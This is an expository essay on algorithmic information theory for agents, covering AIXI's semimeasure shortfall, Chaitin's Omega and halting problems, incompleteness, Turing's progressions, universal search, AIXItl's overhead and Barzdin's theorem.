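The probabilities of all possible observations add up to 0.9, which makes the mixture a semimeasure. For a history h, an action a and possible observations e, the shortfall is

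L(h, a) = 1 − Σ P(e | h, a).

The missing 0.1 comes from the looping program. If a light comes on, Bayes' theorem removes that program from the mixture, because it assigned no probability to either colour.

Adding finite sequences as possible outcomes can restore the total probability to one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a semimeasure that starts with a total of one as the distribution of an output that may be finite or infinite. The weight missing at each point is the probability that the sequence ends there. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences fits this description. This distribution doesn't determine what ending means for the agent, or how good or bad it is.

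The agent also cannot avoid the question by removing faulty programs beforehand, because no algorithm can pick out the programs that always produce another observation.

### Rescaling

The simplest treatment is to divide each probability by the total:

P′(e | h, a) = P(e | h, a) / Σ P(e′ | h, a).

Green then has probability 2/3 and red 1/3. This is Solomonoff normalization, which ignores a program at the steps where the program makes no prediction but still uses its earlier predictions.

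One could instead exclude from the start every program that will eventually stop producing output. Leike and Hutter call the result the measure mixture and report that it is not even limit computable, whereas the Solomonoff-normalized prior is. It is harder to determine whether a program will stall at some future step than whether it has already produced an answer.

When choosing between actions, an agent that rescales treats each as certain to produce an observation, even if one leads to a 10% shortfall and another to 90%. This is reasonable if the shortfall is only a defect in the agent's models, but reckless if something really can end the interaction.

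### Death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its probability of dying. An agent that receives no further observation cannot act again, because its policy needs a complete history as input. They prove that every policy has the same value in an environment with a shortfall as in one where the missing probability leads to a permanent state with zero reward at every step.

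Death has a value of zero because rewards that never arrive add nothing to the sum, so this value needs no separate assumption. If an agent knows its environment and all rewards are non-negative, it avoids actions that lead to certain death, provided some action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it seeks them out.

In ordinary decision theory, adding the same constant to every utility changes no choices. With a semimeasure, whose probabilities can add up to less than one, it can change them, because adding a constant to each reward leaves death at zero and so makes death relatively better or worse. Leike and Hutter therefore allow rewards to be shifted and rescaled only if the environment's probabilities add up to one. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire that would make a dangerously capable AI system destroy itself, though they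 concede that such a system would itself be dangerous.

As an agent that learns about its environment survives, its estimate of its chance of dying falls. Suppose it starts with equal confidence in a risky model, whose probabilities sum to 0.9 at every step, and in the same model rescaled so that they sum to 1. Each observation multiplies the odds of the risky model by 0.9, so its probability is 11% after 20 observations and 0.5% after 50. Observations can only lower these odds, because the agent cannot observe its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, AIXI's estimated chance of dying at the next step approaches zero along the actions it takes, even if the true chance does not.

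This doesn't apply to actions AIXI never takes. If walking off a cliff means certain death and AIXI always stays away from the edge, the risky and rescaled models predict the same observations, so its experience gives it no reason to abandon the risky one.

It is doubtful that the shortfall measures danger. A program can model the agent's destruction by printing blank observations with zero reward forever, which produces no shortfall. A program can also produce a shortfall by getting stuck in a calculation that has nothing to do with the agent's safety. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong arguments that the shortfall tends to coincide with a chance of death.

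### Ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the shortfall as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for every way of dividing the missing weight among the possible continuations. In the example with the lights, the probability of green could be anything from 0.6 to 0.7, and red has the remaining probability.

A set of distributions doesn't determine a choice by itself. Wyeth and Hutter value each policy by its worst distribution, which they calculate with the *Choquet integral*, a way of averaging that works when probabilities don't add up to one. For a single decision with a finite number of outcomes, this comes to

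Σ P(e | h, a) · U(e) + L(h, a) · U_min,

where U_min is the utility of the worst possible continuation.

If rewards are never negative and zero is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives zero reward at every step, so this value equals the one under the death reading. The two values can differ when the lowest reward is not zero. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky action gives 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). Always taking the safe action has value 1, and always taking the risky one has value 2/3 if the missing probability means death. But if every reward must be 1 or 2, even the worst continuation gives 1 at each step, so the value of always taking the risky action rises to 4/3. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 instead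 gives it a value of 2.

The worst-case value has the computational advantage that its estimate never falls as more programs answer. Until a program answers, the agent gives that program's weight the worst utility, so an answer can't lower the estimate. Wyeth and Hutter prove a general result of this kind for continuous, non-negative utility functions that can themselves be approximated from below, though they point out that it doesn't directly improve the known result on limit-computable approximations to AIXI. Under the death reading with negative rewards, an answer can lower the estimate, and the value generally can't be approximated from below.

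But the death reading is more flexible, because it allows any utility for a history that ends. Death could be better than the worst way of continuing to live, or worse than every way of continuing. The worst-case rule always gives an ended history the utility of its worst continuation, so it can't represent every attitude to death. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and that a philosophically justified way of rescaling might be preferable.

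### Two actions and a 10% shortfall

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, with utilities ranging from 0 to 10. Action A is certain to give 9.5. Under action B, programs with 90% of the weight predict an outcome worth 10, and the rest never return an answer. The table also gives the values after subtracting 10 from every utility, so the scale runs from −10 to 0.

| Treatment of the missing 10% | A and B, scale 0 to 10 | A and B, scale −10 to 0 | Choice |
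|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | 9.5 and 10 | −0.5 and 0 | B on both scales |
| Death, with an implicit utility of 0 | 9.5 and 9 | −0.5 and 0 | A on the first scale, B on the second |
| Ignorance, valued at the worst case | 9.5 and 9 | −0.5 and −1 | A on both scales |

On the first scale, B is better whenever the missing 10% has an average utility above 5, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. Rescaling in effect gives the missing 10% a utility of 10, the average of the outcomes that the other programs predict. Treating it as death gives it a utility of 0, which is the worst value on the first scale and the best on the second. An agent could avoid this reversal by including death as an explicit outcome whose utility shifts along with the others, but it would then have to decide whether death's utility on the first scale is above or below 5.

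The worst-case rule depends on which outcomes the agent considers possible, though not on the zero point. If the worst possible outcome were 6 on the first scale, B would be worth 9 + 0.6 = 9.6, and the agent would choose it.

A resource-bounded agent also never observes the true shortfall. It knows only the total weight of the programs that have not yet produced a prediction, and some of those may be slow rather than stuck. Suppose programs with 80% of the weight have predicted an outcome worth 10 for action B and the other 20% are still running. If every possible outcome, including death, is worth between 0 and 10, then B is worth between 8 and 10. An agent whose alternative is worth 7 can take B immediately, however it interprets the shortfall. If the alternative is worth 9.5, further predictions could change its choice, and it should keep running the programs only while the expected improvement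 outweighs the loss from waiting.

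## Information that settles halting questions

An agent waiting for programs to halt could do without probabilities if someone told it when to stop waiting, and the message can be very short. Suppose the agent holds tickets on 1,000 programs and learns that exactly 613 of them halt. It runs all 1,000 in parallel until 613 have stopped. The other 387 will never halt, whether or not any theory can prove it.

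The number of programs that halt, out of 1,000, can be anything from 0 to 1,000, so recording it takes about 10 bits. A list with a separate answer for each program takes 1,000 bits. The count is enough because an agent that runs all the programs will eventually see every halting program stop, and it only needs the count to know when no more will.

A rougher count, such as "between 608 and 623 halt", is still useful and takes about 6 bits. The agent runs the programs until 608 have stopped. If it then judges that the remaining 392 never halt, it is wrong about at most 15 of them. Each bit removed from the count roughly doubles this maximum.

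The name of the slowest halting program also takes about 10 bits and works just as well. Levin, in *Forbidden Information*, credits this observation to Janis Barzdin. To find out whether a program halts, the agent runs it alongside the slowest one and can ignore the other 998.

The agent can't fully check such a message. If the true count is higher than 613, a 614th program will eventually halt and expose the error, perhaps after the agent has sold the ticket. If the true count is lower, the agent will wait forever for a 613th program to halt, and nothing it observes will show that the count was wrong.

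### The digits of Ω

Chaitin's Ω extends this method to programs of every length. On a universal machine whose valid programs never extend one another,

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), taken over the programs p that halt.

Ω is in effect a count of halting programs that gives short ones more weight. Its first n binary digits settle every program of up to n bits. *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* explains how to use them:

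1. Let w be the number that the first n digits give. Ω is then above w and below w + 2^(−n).
2. Run all programs in parallel, starting longer ones as the run goes on. Whenever a program p halts, add 2^(−|p|) to a running total.
3. Stop when the total reaches w.
4. Any program of at most n bits that is still running will never halt. If it did, it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Ω.

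Suppose the first three binary digits of Ω are 101, so w = 0.625. Program 0 halts and adds 0.5. Program 1000 then adds 0.0625, and programs 10010 and 10100 add 0.03125 each, which brings the total to 0.625. If program 110 is still running, it will never halt, because halting would add 0.125 and raise the total to 0.75, and Ω is less than 0.75.

Tadaki (2009), in *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems*, proves that this is nearly the best possible use of the digits of Ω. If f is a computable function that grows without limit, no method can use n digits to decide whether each program of up to n + f(n) bits halts.

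According to *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2017), the first 7,780 bits of Ω for one universal machine are enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Those bits take up less than a kilobyte, and they also settle whether each other program of up to 7,780 bits halts. An agent that cares only about the Riemann hypothesis needs a single bit, the answer, so Ω saves space only when there are many questions.

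### Short hints and long tables

By the time the total reaches w, every halting program of up to n bits has stopped. The procedure therefore runs at least as long as the slowest of them, so its running time grows faster than every computable function, as the busy beaver function does.

Enough digits to cover all six-state Turing machines would settle whether Antihydra halts. But the agent could not finish the procedure until the record six-state machine had halted, which would take far longer than anyone could wait.

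Storing the answer for every string avoids the wait. There are about 2.1 billion strings of 1 to 30 bits, and the table below compares four ways to record which of them are halting programs.

| Stored information | Size | How the agent gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| An answer for each string | 268 megabytes | Looks it up |
| The number that halt | 31 bits | Runs all of them until that many have halted |
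| The first 30 digits of Ω | 30 bits | Runs programs of every length until the total reaches w |
| The name of the slowest one that halts | 31 bits | Runs it beside the program in question |

An agent with one of the short hints could build the full table, but only after waiting for the slowest program to halt.

A full table of the halting programs of up to n bits doesn't quite determine the first n digits of Ω, because longer programs also add to Ω, and enough of them can change an early digit. Tadaki shows that the table is enough to compute the first n − f(n) digits, give or take a constant, for every n if and only if the sum of 2^(−f(n)) over all n is finite. Here f(n) is the number of digits lost, so a loss of 1.01 · log₂ n digits is enough, but a loss of log₂ n is not.

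People have computed some digits exactly. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* describes a calculation for a particular machine. The calculation first found all the machine's halting programs of up to 84 bits, but it also required a proof that longer programs could not add enough to change the digits. *Incompleteness, Complexity, Randomness and Beyond* reports that this gave only 63 exact digits.

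### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

A theory can prove only finitely many digits of Ω because there is a limit to the complexity it can prove any string has. For every sound theory T that contains elementary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, there is a number L such that T cannot prove "x has complexity above L" for any particular string x.

The proof uses a program that searches T's theorems for one of the form "x has complexity above 10,000" and prints that x. Suppose this program, including its description of T's axioms, is 8,000 bits long. If it found such a theorem, it would print a string with complexity above 10,000. But the string's complexity would be at most 8,000, because an 8,000-bit program printed it. T therefore has no such theorem.

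Almost all the statements that T fails to prove are true, because fewer than one in 2^9,999 of the 20,000-bit strings have complexity of 10,000 or less. Each statement is also a claim about non-halting, since it means that every program of up to 10,000 bits either runs forever or prints something other than x.

L is roughly the length of the search program, most of which may be the description of T. *Surprises in Logic* reports a programmer's estimate that L is a few kilobytes for a reasonable programming language and system of mathematics. If that is right, no proof in that system can show that a particular file, however large and disordered, can only be produced by a program longer than a few kilobytes.

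*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states that a theory whose axioms have complexity K(T) can determine at most K(T) + c digits of Ω, where c is a constant. The first n digits of Ω, like the number of halting programs of up to n bits, have no description much shorter than n bits. A theory that determined more digits than the limit allows would provide such a description. For the machine in Chaitin's *The Limits of Mathematics*, the complexity of the first n digits is always above n − 1,883.

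A theory may fall far short of this limit. Barmpalias describes Robert Solovay's construction of a universal machine for which ZFC cannot determine a single digit of Ω.

### Why axioms have no weight

Chaitin (1974) proposed measuring the difficulty of proving theorems partly by the number of bits of axioms they need. He later summarized the idea by saying that ten pounds of axioms can't yield a twenty-pound theorem. Taken literally, this is false. If n is a number with a million random digits, any theory of arithmetic proves "n = n", and this theorem takes far more bits to describe than the axioms do.

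Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, traces the criticism of the principle. Michiel van Lambalgen objected in 1989 that the complexity of axioms is not a good measure of information. Don Fallis pointed out in 1996 that every sound theory proves infinitely many theorems more complex than itself, because only finitely many sentences are less complex. Panu Raatikainen explained in 1998 that Chaitin's theorem limits the complexity that a theorem can *assert* of a string, while the principle mistakenly applies that limit to the complexity of the theorem's own text. Chaitin had already replaced the principle in 1992 with a version about asserted complexity, which merely restates his incompleteness theorem.

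In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, Calude and Jürgensen tried to save the principle by subtracting a sentence's length from its complexity. Salehi gives counterexamples of the form "if 0 = 1, then φ". These sentences are provable in every theory, but their adjusted complexity is almost as high as that of φ, which can be arbitrarily high.

No other whole-number weight would do much better. A contradiction proves everything, so it must weigh at least as much as any other theory, and a tautology follows from everything, so it must weigh the least. Only finitely many whole numbers lie between these two weights, but there are infinitely many theories of arithmetic of increasing strength. Salehi concludes that infinitely many theories must share a weight.

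An axiom can contain a lot of information and still be nearly useless. Suppose an agent tosses a coin n times and adds the axiom that the resulting string has Kolmogorov complexity of at least n − 1,000. The axiom is false with probability below 2^(−1,000), and for large n the original theory cannot prove it. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) shows that such axioms don't help with any question chosen before the coin is tossed.

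To see why, let φ be the statement that a certain program never halts. Peano arithmetic can prove that fewer than one in 2^1,000 of these possible axioms are false. If a larger fraction implied φ, at least one axiom implying φ would be true, so Peano arithmetic could prove φ without any coin tosses. Random axioms can still make some proofs much shorter, unless the problem classes NP and PSPACE are the same, and most researchers believe they are different.

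But one particular n-bit string gives an axiom that settles whether each program of up to n − c bits halts, for some constant c. Let r be the first n-bit string, in alphabetical order, with complexity of at least n. An agent that adds this fact about r as an axiom can wait until programs shorter than n bits have printed every earlier n-bit string. Any program of up to n − c bits that is still running then will never halt. If one of them did halt later, its running time would be enough to identify r, and r would have a description shorter than n bits.

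The axiom about r therefore proves every true claim that a program of up to n − c bits never halts. Bienvenu and colleagues also show that if "at least n" is weakened to "at least n − c · log n" for a suitable constant c, the axioms for all n together no longer prove every true Π1 sentence. Valuing axioms at a fixed rate per bit would assign the same value to the axiom about r and a coin-toss axiom of the same length.

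### Turing's progressions

The axiom about r would be useful, but nobody knows how to find r. Alan Turing studied a source of new axioms that looks easier to use. Anyone who trusts a theory T should also trust Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, although T cannot prove it. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, describes how Turing repeated this step:

- T₀ is Peano arithmetic.
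- T₁ is T₀ with Con(T₀) added, T₂ is T₁ with Con(T₁) added, and so on.
- T_ω contains the axioms of all these theories.
- T_(ω+1) is T_ω with Con(T_ω) added, and the process can continue from there.

Each new theory proves that a search for a contradiction in the previous one never halts. A million such extensions add only a few dozen bits to the description of the axioms, because one short instruction generates all the new axioms. By Chaitin's theorem, this raises the limit on how many digits of Ω can be proved by only a few dozen.

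Turing nevertheless proved that for every true Π1 sentence, some progression of this kind proves it by stage ω + 1. This seems to imply that an agent could establish that any non-halting program never halts just by repeatedly trusting consistency.

The meaning of Con(T_ω), however, depends on how T_ω is described, because the statement has to refer to a program that lists infinitely many axioms, and many programs produce the same list. A simplified version of Turing's construction exploits this. For any program p, it uses a listing program that checks at each step t whether p is still running after t steps. The listing program prints the next ordinary axiom if p is still running and "0 = 1" if p has halted.

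The list contains exactly the ordinary axioms if p never halts, and it also includes "0 = 1" if p halts. The statement "this list is consistent" therefore implies that p never halts, and adding that statement as an axiom makes this provable in a few lines.

An agent can write such a list for any p. If p halts after a trillion steps, the list is inconsistent, but it looks like a good one until then. To choose a list worth trusting, the agent must already know that p never halts. Turing wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value", because choosing the description assumes the truth of the sentence. The proof does not depend on the earlier consistency statements.

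Solomon Feferman extended the result in 1962 by adding a stronger axiom at each step, roughly "whatever the previous theory proves is true". His progressions of theories prove every true sentence of arithmetic, including true Π2 sentences such as "this program halts on every input". *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) points out that his proof also depends on non-standard definitions of the axioms.

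An agent could accept only natural lists, not contrived ones. That would avoid the trick, but Turing's theorem would then no longer guarantee an answer. Logicians also have no general account of what makes a description natural, as *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) notes.

### Learning axioms from experience

A post on LessWrong suggested that an agent could obtain stronger axioms by learning. In its example, an agent starts as a "10 kg" program and acquires 10 kg of knowledge from observation. It can then prove facts about a 12 kg successor, decide to trust it, and hand over its data. The successor has a stronger theory, so it learns faster and can settle more halting questions. The post suggested that this might explain why people can't solve the halting problem in general but often succeed with the programs they care about, which are small compared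 with people's theories.

The weights in kilograms come from Chaitin's slogan, so they can't support the argument. Small programs can also be hard to settle, as a commenter objected. Antihydra's transition table takes about seven bytes, but nobody has settled whether Antihydra halts, even with much longer theories.

Another commenter said it was trivial that some program can settle whether each program of up to n bits halts. A program with a built-in table of about 2ⁿ answers can do it, but there is no general method for finding the table. The author replied that the agent would actually discover its theories by working up Turing's progressions, and conceded that explaining how was the hard part. This does not answer the objection, because Turing's progressions require a choice that depends on the missing answers. The digits of Ω shrink the table from about 2ⁿ bits to n, but an agent has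 no general method for finding them either.

The most precise objection came from a commenter who argued that an agent shouldn't expect to gain digits of Ω unless its observations come from an uncomputable source. Running programs and seeing some of them halt gives the agent better and better lower bounds on Ω, but no upper bound, because a program that is still running may halt later. If a mechanical process could supply ever better upper bounds, it would determine all the digits and so solve the halting problem.

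The digits of a lower bound may differ from those of the final total. If the total so far is 0.0111 in binary, one more four-bit program that halts raises it to 0.1000 and changes all four digits.

This objection is correct about observation, but an agent can also get upper bounds from proofs. Ω is at most 1, and each proof that a valid program p never halts lowers the upper bound by 2^(−|p|). A combination of programming and proof could determine 63 digits this way. Any one theory can determine only finitely many digits, so the agent needs new axioms to continue, which raises the question of whether experience can justify them.

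### Belief without proof

The author replied that an agent can reason inductively, as people do. If a program has run for a very long time and seems to contain an endlessly growing recursion, the agent has good reason to believe it won't halt, and can look for a proof later. The agent could likewise become more confident in an axiom the longer it goes without deriving a contradiction. A critic answered that busy beavers also run for a very long time in what looks like an endless recursion, and then halt.

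The inductive argument is stronger for axioms than for single programs. Suppose a theory contains elementary arithmetic and proves that a program p never halts. If p did halt, the theory could also prove that p halts, using the record of the run, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if such a theory is consistent, every non-halting claim it proves is true. An agent that is 99% sure that a theory is consistent can be at least 99% sure that all these claims are true at once.

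A consistent theory can prove that a program halts when it never does. If ZFC is consistent, then ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is also consistent. The new theory proves that a search for a contradiction in ZFC halts, which is false, and no amount of experience would reveal a contradiction in the new theory.

The agent's confidence also depends on its belief that one more program never halts, the one that searches the new theory for a contradiction. The agent can watch this program run, but how much a long run without a contradiction raises its confidence depends on its prior and its assumption about running times. If the belief is wrong, the agent can be wrong about many programs at once, because an inconsistent theory proves that every program never halts, including those that do.

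Logical inductors, the markets in mathematical claims, give this reply some mathematical support. An inductor over Peano arithmetic learns to rely on ZFC for questions with a deadline, but its bets on whether a program ever halts still reflect doubt about ZFC.

Mathematicians already choose some axioms for reasons other than proof. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* quotes Chaitin's "quasi-empirical" view that new axioms can be justified "by their fertile consequences", even if they are not self-evident. Walsh describes a pattern that might guide the choice. "Natural" theories, meaning those that arise in practice, can be ranked by strength, although logicians can construct pairs of theories in which neither is stronger than the other. Strong extensions of set theory with different motivations also agree about arithmetic, which an agent could take as evidence that their arithmetical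 consequences are true. But the pattern might reflect a shortage of examples, and nobody has defined "natural" precisely enough to prove that it holds.

One commenter thought the upgrade in the post was pointless because, if the original agent and its data can prove that the successor is reliable, they are already at least as powerful as the successor. The author answered that the successor would need less data to reach the same conclusions. That is a reason to upgrade, but it doesn't explain how the successor would obtain answers that the original agent's theory and data did not already determine.

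### Could the answers come from the physical world?

Levin gives the strongest argument against an unlimited supply of new axioms. Gödel's theorem shows that no program can list the axioms of a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic, but it leaves open whether some other physical process could. Dice, for example, can produce long strings that nobody can compress to half their length, which no program can do. Levin also describes an artificial theory that no program can complete but that coin tosses complete with 99% probability. Gödel hoped that mathematicians would keep recognizing new axioms from the meaning of their concepts, in a way that no machine could imitate.

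Levin shows that tossing coins doesn't work for arithmetic. The task concerns programs that output "yes" or "no" if they halt. Every n-bit program must be assigned an answer that matches its output if it halts, and programs that never halt may be assigned either answer. A program that tosses coins succeeds with a probability of only about 2^(−n).

To cover other physical processes, he uses mutual information, K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), which is the number of bits saved by describing two strings together. He proposes an "Independence Postulate", which holds that if an n-bit mathematical statement defines x, and k bits of instructions are enough to locate y in the physical world, then x and y share fewer than n + k + c bits of mutual information, for some small constant c. Suppose 1,000 bits define Ω and a 128-bit address locates a file. The file, however long, then contains fewer than 1,128 +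 c bits of information about Ω.

Levin supports the postulate with theorems showing that computation can't increase a string's information about a fixed target by more than a small constant, and that random processes can add k bits only with a probability of about 2^(−k). He concedes that the postulate is unprovable, and compares it to the physical principle that one can't generate power from uniform heat. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) notes that he doesn't fully specify what counts as physically obtainable.

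If the postulate is true, no agent can keep learning digits of Ω forever. But the postulate still allows a thousand bits in the example, and a thousand digits of Ω would settle whether each program of up to a thousand bits halts. The postulate therefore counts against the LessWrong proposal as a route to ever stronger theories, but not against an agent that learns a few good axioms.

### Kosoy's question

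An agent that learns mathematics indefinitely may not be learning anything deep. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, asked whether computable mathematics has finite information content. No program can predict the result of every computation, so there are always new facts to learn, but most of them might be noise.

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't separate noise from meaningful information, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* also points out. A million coin flips have very high complexity but no pattern worth learning. Kosoy made this distinction precise by asking whether there is a fixed program A and an infinite random sequence R such that A, with access to R, can determine the result of any computation. If such a pair exists, A contains all the patterns in computable mathematics, and the remaining information is noise.

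The digits of Ω are random in the standard sense, and A can use them to find out whether a computation halts before running it to get the result. As Kosoy noted in a correction, A is guaranteed to halt only if R is Ω. If R's digits give a number higher than Ω, A waits forever for a total that the halting programs never reach.

This answer reveals little about mathematics. As Kosoy mentions, every infinite sequence is computable from some random one, so by the same test the list of all true sentences of arithmetic, or any other infinite list of facts, would have finite content. "Noise" is also a misleading name for Ω, because a kilobyte of its digits could settle the Riemann hypothesis.

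Kosoy therefore considered a version for agents with limited resources. A would have to work within a limit on time or memory, and R would only have to look random to observers with the same limit. A positive answer would mean that such an agent could learn every pattern, and a negative answer would mean that it could always find more. Kosoy left the question open and suspected that it needed a different formulation, because A might stay within its limit only when it has the correct R.

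## How running time and program length trade against each other

A short hint such as the digits of Ω saves an agent an enormous amount of storage, but no program can compute how long the agent must then wait. Less extreme trades between information and computing have definite rates.

Halpern and Pass give the example of a safe that holds a secret worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The combination is a 40-digit binary number, and the agent has time for 2²⁰ tries, or about a million. The chance of opening the safe is 2²⁰/2⁴⁰, so trying is worth about 95 cents. If the agent learns the first 20 digits, it has time to test every remaining combination, and trying is worth the full $1,000,000.

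The usual formula for the value of information gives the 20 digits no value, because they don't change the probability of any possible secret. Halpern and Pass instead compare the best program before and after the hint:

value of a hint = E[ max EU(M | hint) ] − max EU(M),

where each maximum runs over the programs M available to the agent. Each digit doubles the chance of opening the safe in time. The first digit therefore adds 95 cents and the twentieth adds $500,000. A twenty-first digit would add nothing to the prize, though it would halve the number of tries.

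A machine 2²⁰ times faster would help the agent as much as the 20 digits. Halpern and Pass also prove a general result about zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Formally, the listener could have produced a similar conversation alone, with some extra computing. If this takes at most twice as long as the listener's part in the real conversation, the conversation is worth no more to the listener than a machine twice as fast. The result assumes that the listener already knows the statement is true and knows how its own programs behave.

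### Universal search

Levin combined program length and running time in a single measure of complexity:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : program p prints x within t steps }.

In Kt(x), doubling the running time counts as much as adding one bit to the program. Unlike K(x), Kt(x) is computable. A program that stores x and prints it gives an upper limit on Kt(x), and any other program can be discarded once its length plus the logarithm of its running time exceeds that limit. Programs that never halt are discarded in the same way, so there is no need to identify them.

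Levin's universal search applies the same idea to any question whose answers the agent can check, such as a request for the factors of a number or for a proof of a theorem. The method uses a machine on which no valid program extends another:

1. In round i, run each program of length l for 2^(i−l) steps, leaving out programs longer than i bits.
2. Check every output, and stop if one is correct.
3. Otherwise start round i + 1, which has twice as many steps.

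The shares 2^(−l) add up to at most 1, so round i takes at most 2^i steps. If a program of l bits finds an answer and checks it in t steps, it finishes in the first round that gives it t steps. The rounds up to and including that one take fewer than 4 · 2^l · t steps in total. If the program is 40 bits long and takes 1,000 steps, the search takes at most 51 days at a billion steps a second. If the agent already knows 20 of the program's bits, the limit drops to about four seconds.

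Universal search handles non-halting programs by never waiting for one to finish. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) analyze the obvious alternative, in which an agent draws a program at random, runs it until it halts, and draws again if the answer is wrong. They show that the average running time of a draw is infinite, even if an oracle removes every program that never halts. This is because some programs compute their own probability ν and then run for 1/ν steps. Each contributes ν × 1/ν = 1 step to the average, and there are infinitely many of them.

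Guessing part of the answer doesn't change the rate. Suppose an agent must find an n-bit input and can only test candidates. If it guesses the first k bits, it has only 2^(n−k) candidates left to test, but the guess is right with probability 2^(−k). Achille and Soatto divide the running time by the probability of success and call the result "proper time". Here the proper time is 2ⁿ for every k, because each guessed bit halves both the running time and the probability of success.

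Achille and Soatto use this measure to express the value of experience. If past data shortens the description of a solution by b bits, the search becomes 2^b times faster, so saving ten bits makes it about 1,000 times faster. They acknowledge that this follows by simple algebra from their definition of time.

Achille and Soatto's limit on b depends on the process that produces the problems. If a process with a K-bit description produces both the past problems and the new one, experience can shorten the solution by at most about K bits, however many examples the agent has seen. Experience therefore helps little if the process is simple. For human text, they instead assume that the information shared by past and future keeps growing as a power of the amount of text. This assumption fits measurements but has not been proved.

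For questions with checkable answers, any k-bit hint speeds up an agent by a factor of at most about 2^k, because an agent without the hint can try all 2^k possible hints side by side. A hint that gives the first 20 digits of the combination achieves this maximum speedup.

The number of halting programs among 1,000 can be written in about 10 bits, but knowing it can reduce an agent's running time by far more than a factor of 1,024. An agent without this number could try every possible count, getting a new list of answers each time another program halts. But it couldn't tell whether the latest list was final, because it can't confirm that the remaining programs will never halt. The reduction is therefore not limited to a factor of two per bit.

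### The overhead of AIXItl

AIXItl, the time-limited version of AIXI, is meant to do at least as well as any policy of up to l bits that takes up to t steps per decision. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, one could at best hope for an agent that does this in 2^l · t steps. The factor of 2^l comes from running all the candidate policies.

AIXItl can't use universal search directly, because no test shows that an action was the best one. Each candidate policy must therefore output an estimate of its own expected reward. Before its first decision, AIXItl goes through all proofs up to some length l_P and keeps the policies that provably never overestimate this reward. At each decision, it runs these policies and follows the one with the highest estimate. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives a set-up time on the order of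 l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps and a time for each decision on the order of 2^l · t.

The objector on LessWrong understated AIXItl's overhead by describing it as an enormous additive constant. The set-up does add a constant, because it happens only once, but the factor 2^l multiplies the time for every decision. Even if policies were limited to 100 bits and a microsecond, each decision would take 2¹⁰⁰ microseconds, or about 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

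*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* uses chess to illustrate a related version of the agent. Within 2^l · t steps, the agent does better than any brute-force search of the game tree that takes t steps. A player with that much extra time could search more deeply, so the guarantee has little practical value for chess.

The proof requirement also excludes some good policies. Even if a policy never overrates itself, AIXItl ignores it unless a proof of at most l_P bits shows this. Allowing longer proofs admits more policies, but each extra bit roughly doubles the set-up time.

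### Barzdin's theorem

Janis Barzdin proved in 1968 that the information needed to answer a list of questions can depend enormously on the time allowed. His theorem covers any numbered list of yes-or-no questions for which a program can list the questions with the answer "yes". "Does program number i halt?" gives such a list. Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008), in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, state it in two parts:

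- With unlimited time, a program that knows n needs at most log₂ n + c bits to print the first n answers, where c is a constant for the list.
- For some lists, every computable time limit t has a constant c_t between 0 and 1 such that any program that prints the first n answers within t(n) steps has at least c_t · n bits.

The first part follows from the counting argument, since the number of "yes" answers is enough to determine all the answers. For a million questions, that number takes about 20 bits. If c_t is 0.01, a program that must finish within t(n) steps needs at least 10,000 bits to give the same answers. A looser time limit, such as 2ⁿ steps instead of n², may have a smaller c_t, but the number of bits needed still grows in proportion to n.

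One can build a list of the kind in the second part by going through all programs that might compute a time limit. Reserve half of the questions for the first such program, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third and so on. Then, for each program and each stretch of the list:

1. Wait for the program to compute its time limits.
2. Run every description that is too short, for as long as the limit allows, and record what it prints.
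3. Choose answers to the reserved questions that differ from everything recorded, and list the ones that are "yes".

If the program never produces a limit, its reserved answers in that stretch stay "no". If it does produce one, a description that is too short cannot print the right answers in time. The constant c_t depends on how many questions the program has in reserve, so it differs between time limits.

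Barzdin's theorem is the closest formal result to the idea of "trading computation for algorithmic information". It compares how much information a program needs to give the same answers with and without a time limit, and shows that unlimited time can replace all but about log₂ n of the bits. But it describes a jump between these two cases and gives no gradual rate of exchange. On the lists in the second part, a program with only √n bits cannot meet any computable time limit for large n, so the agent can't work out in advance how long such a program will take.

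If the program isn't given n, some lists need about 2 · log₂ n bits at infinitely many lengths, which is still far fewer than n. Kummer proves this in *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets*.

Daylight and colleagues also describe a trade with a computable waiting time. Their procedure runs every program shorter than n − 1 bits for t(n) steps and finds the first n-bit string that none of them printed. Such a string exists because there are 2ⁿ strings and fewer than 2^(n−1) of these programs. Any program shorter than n − 1 bits that prints this string needs more than t(n) steps.

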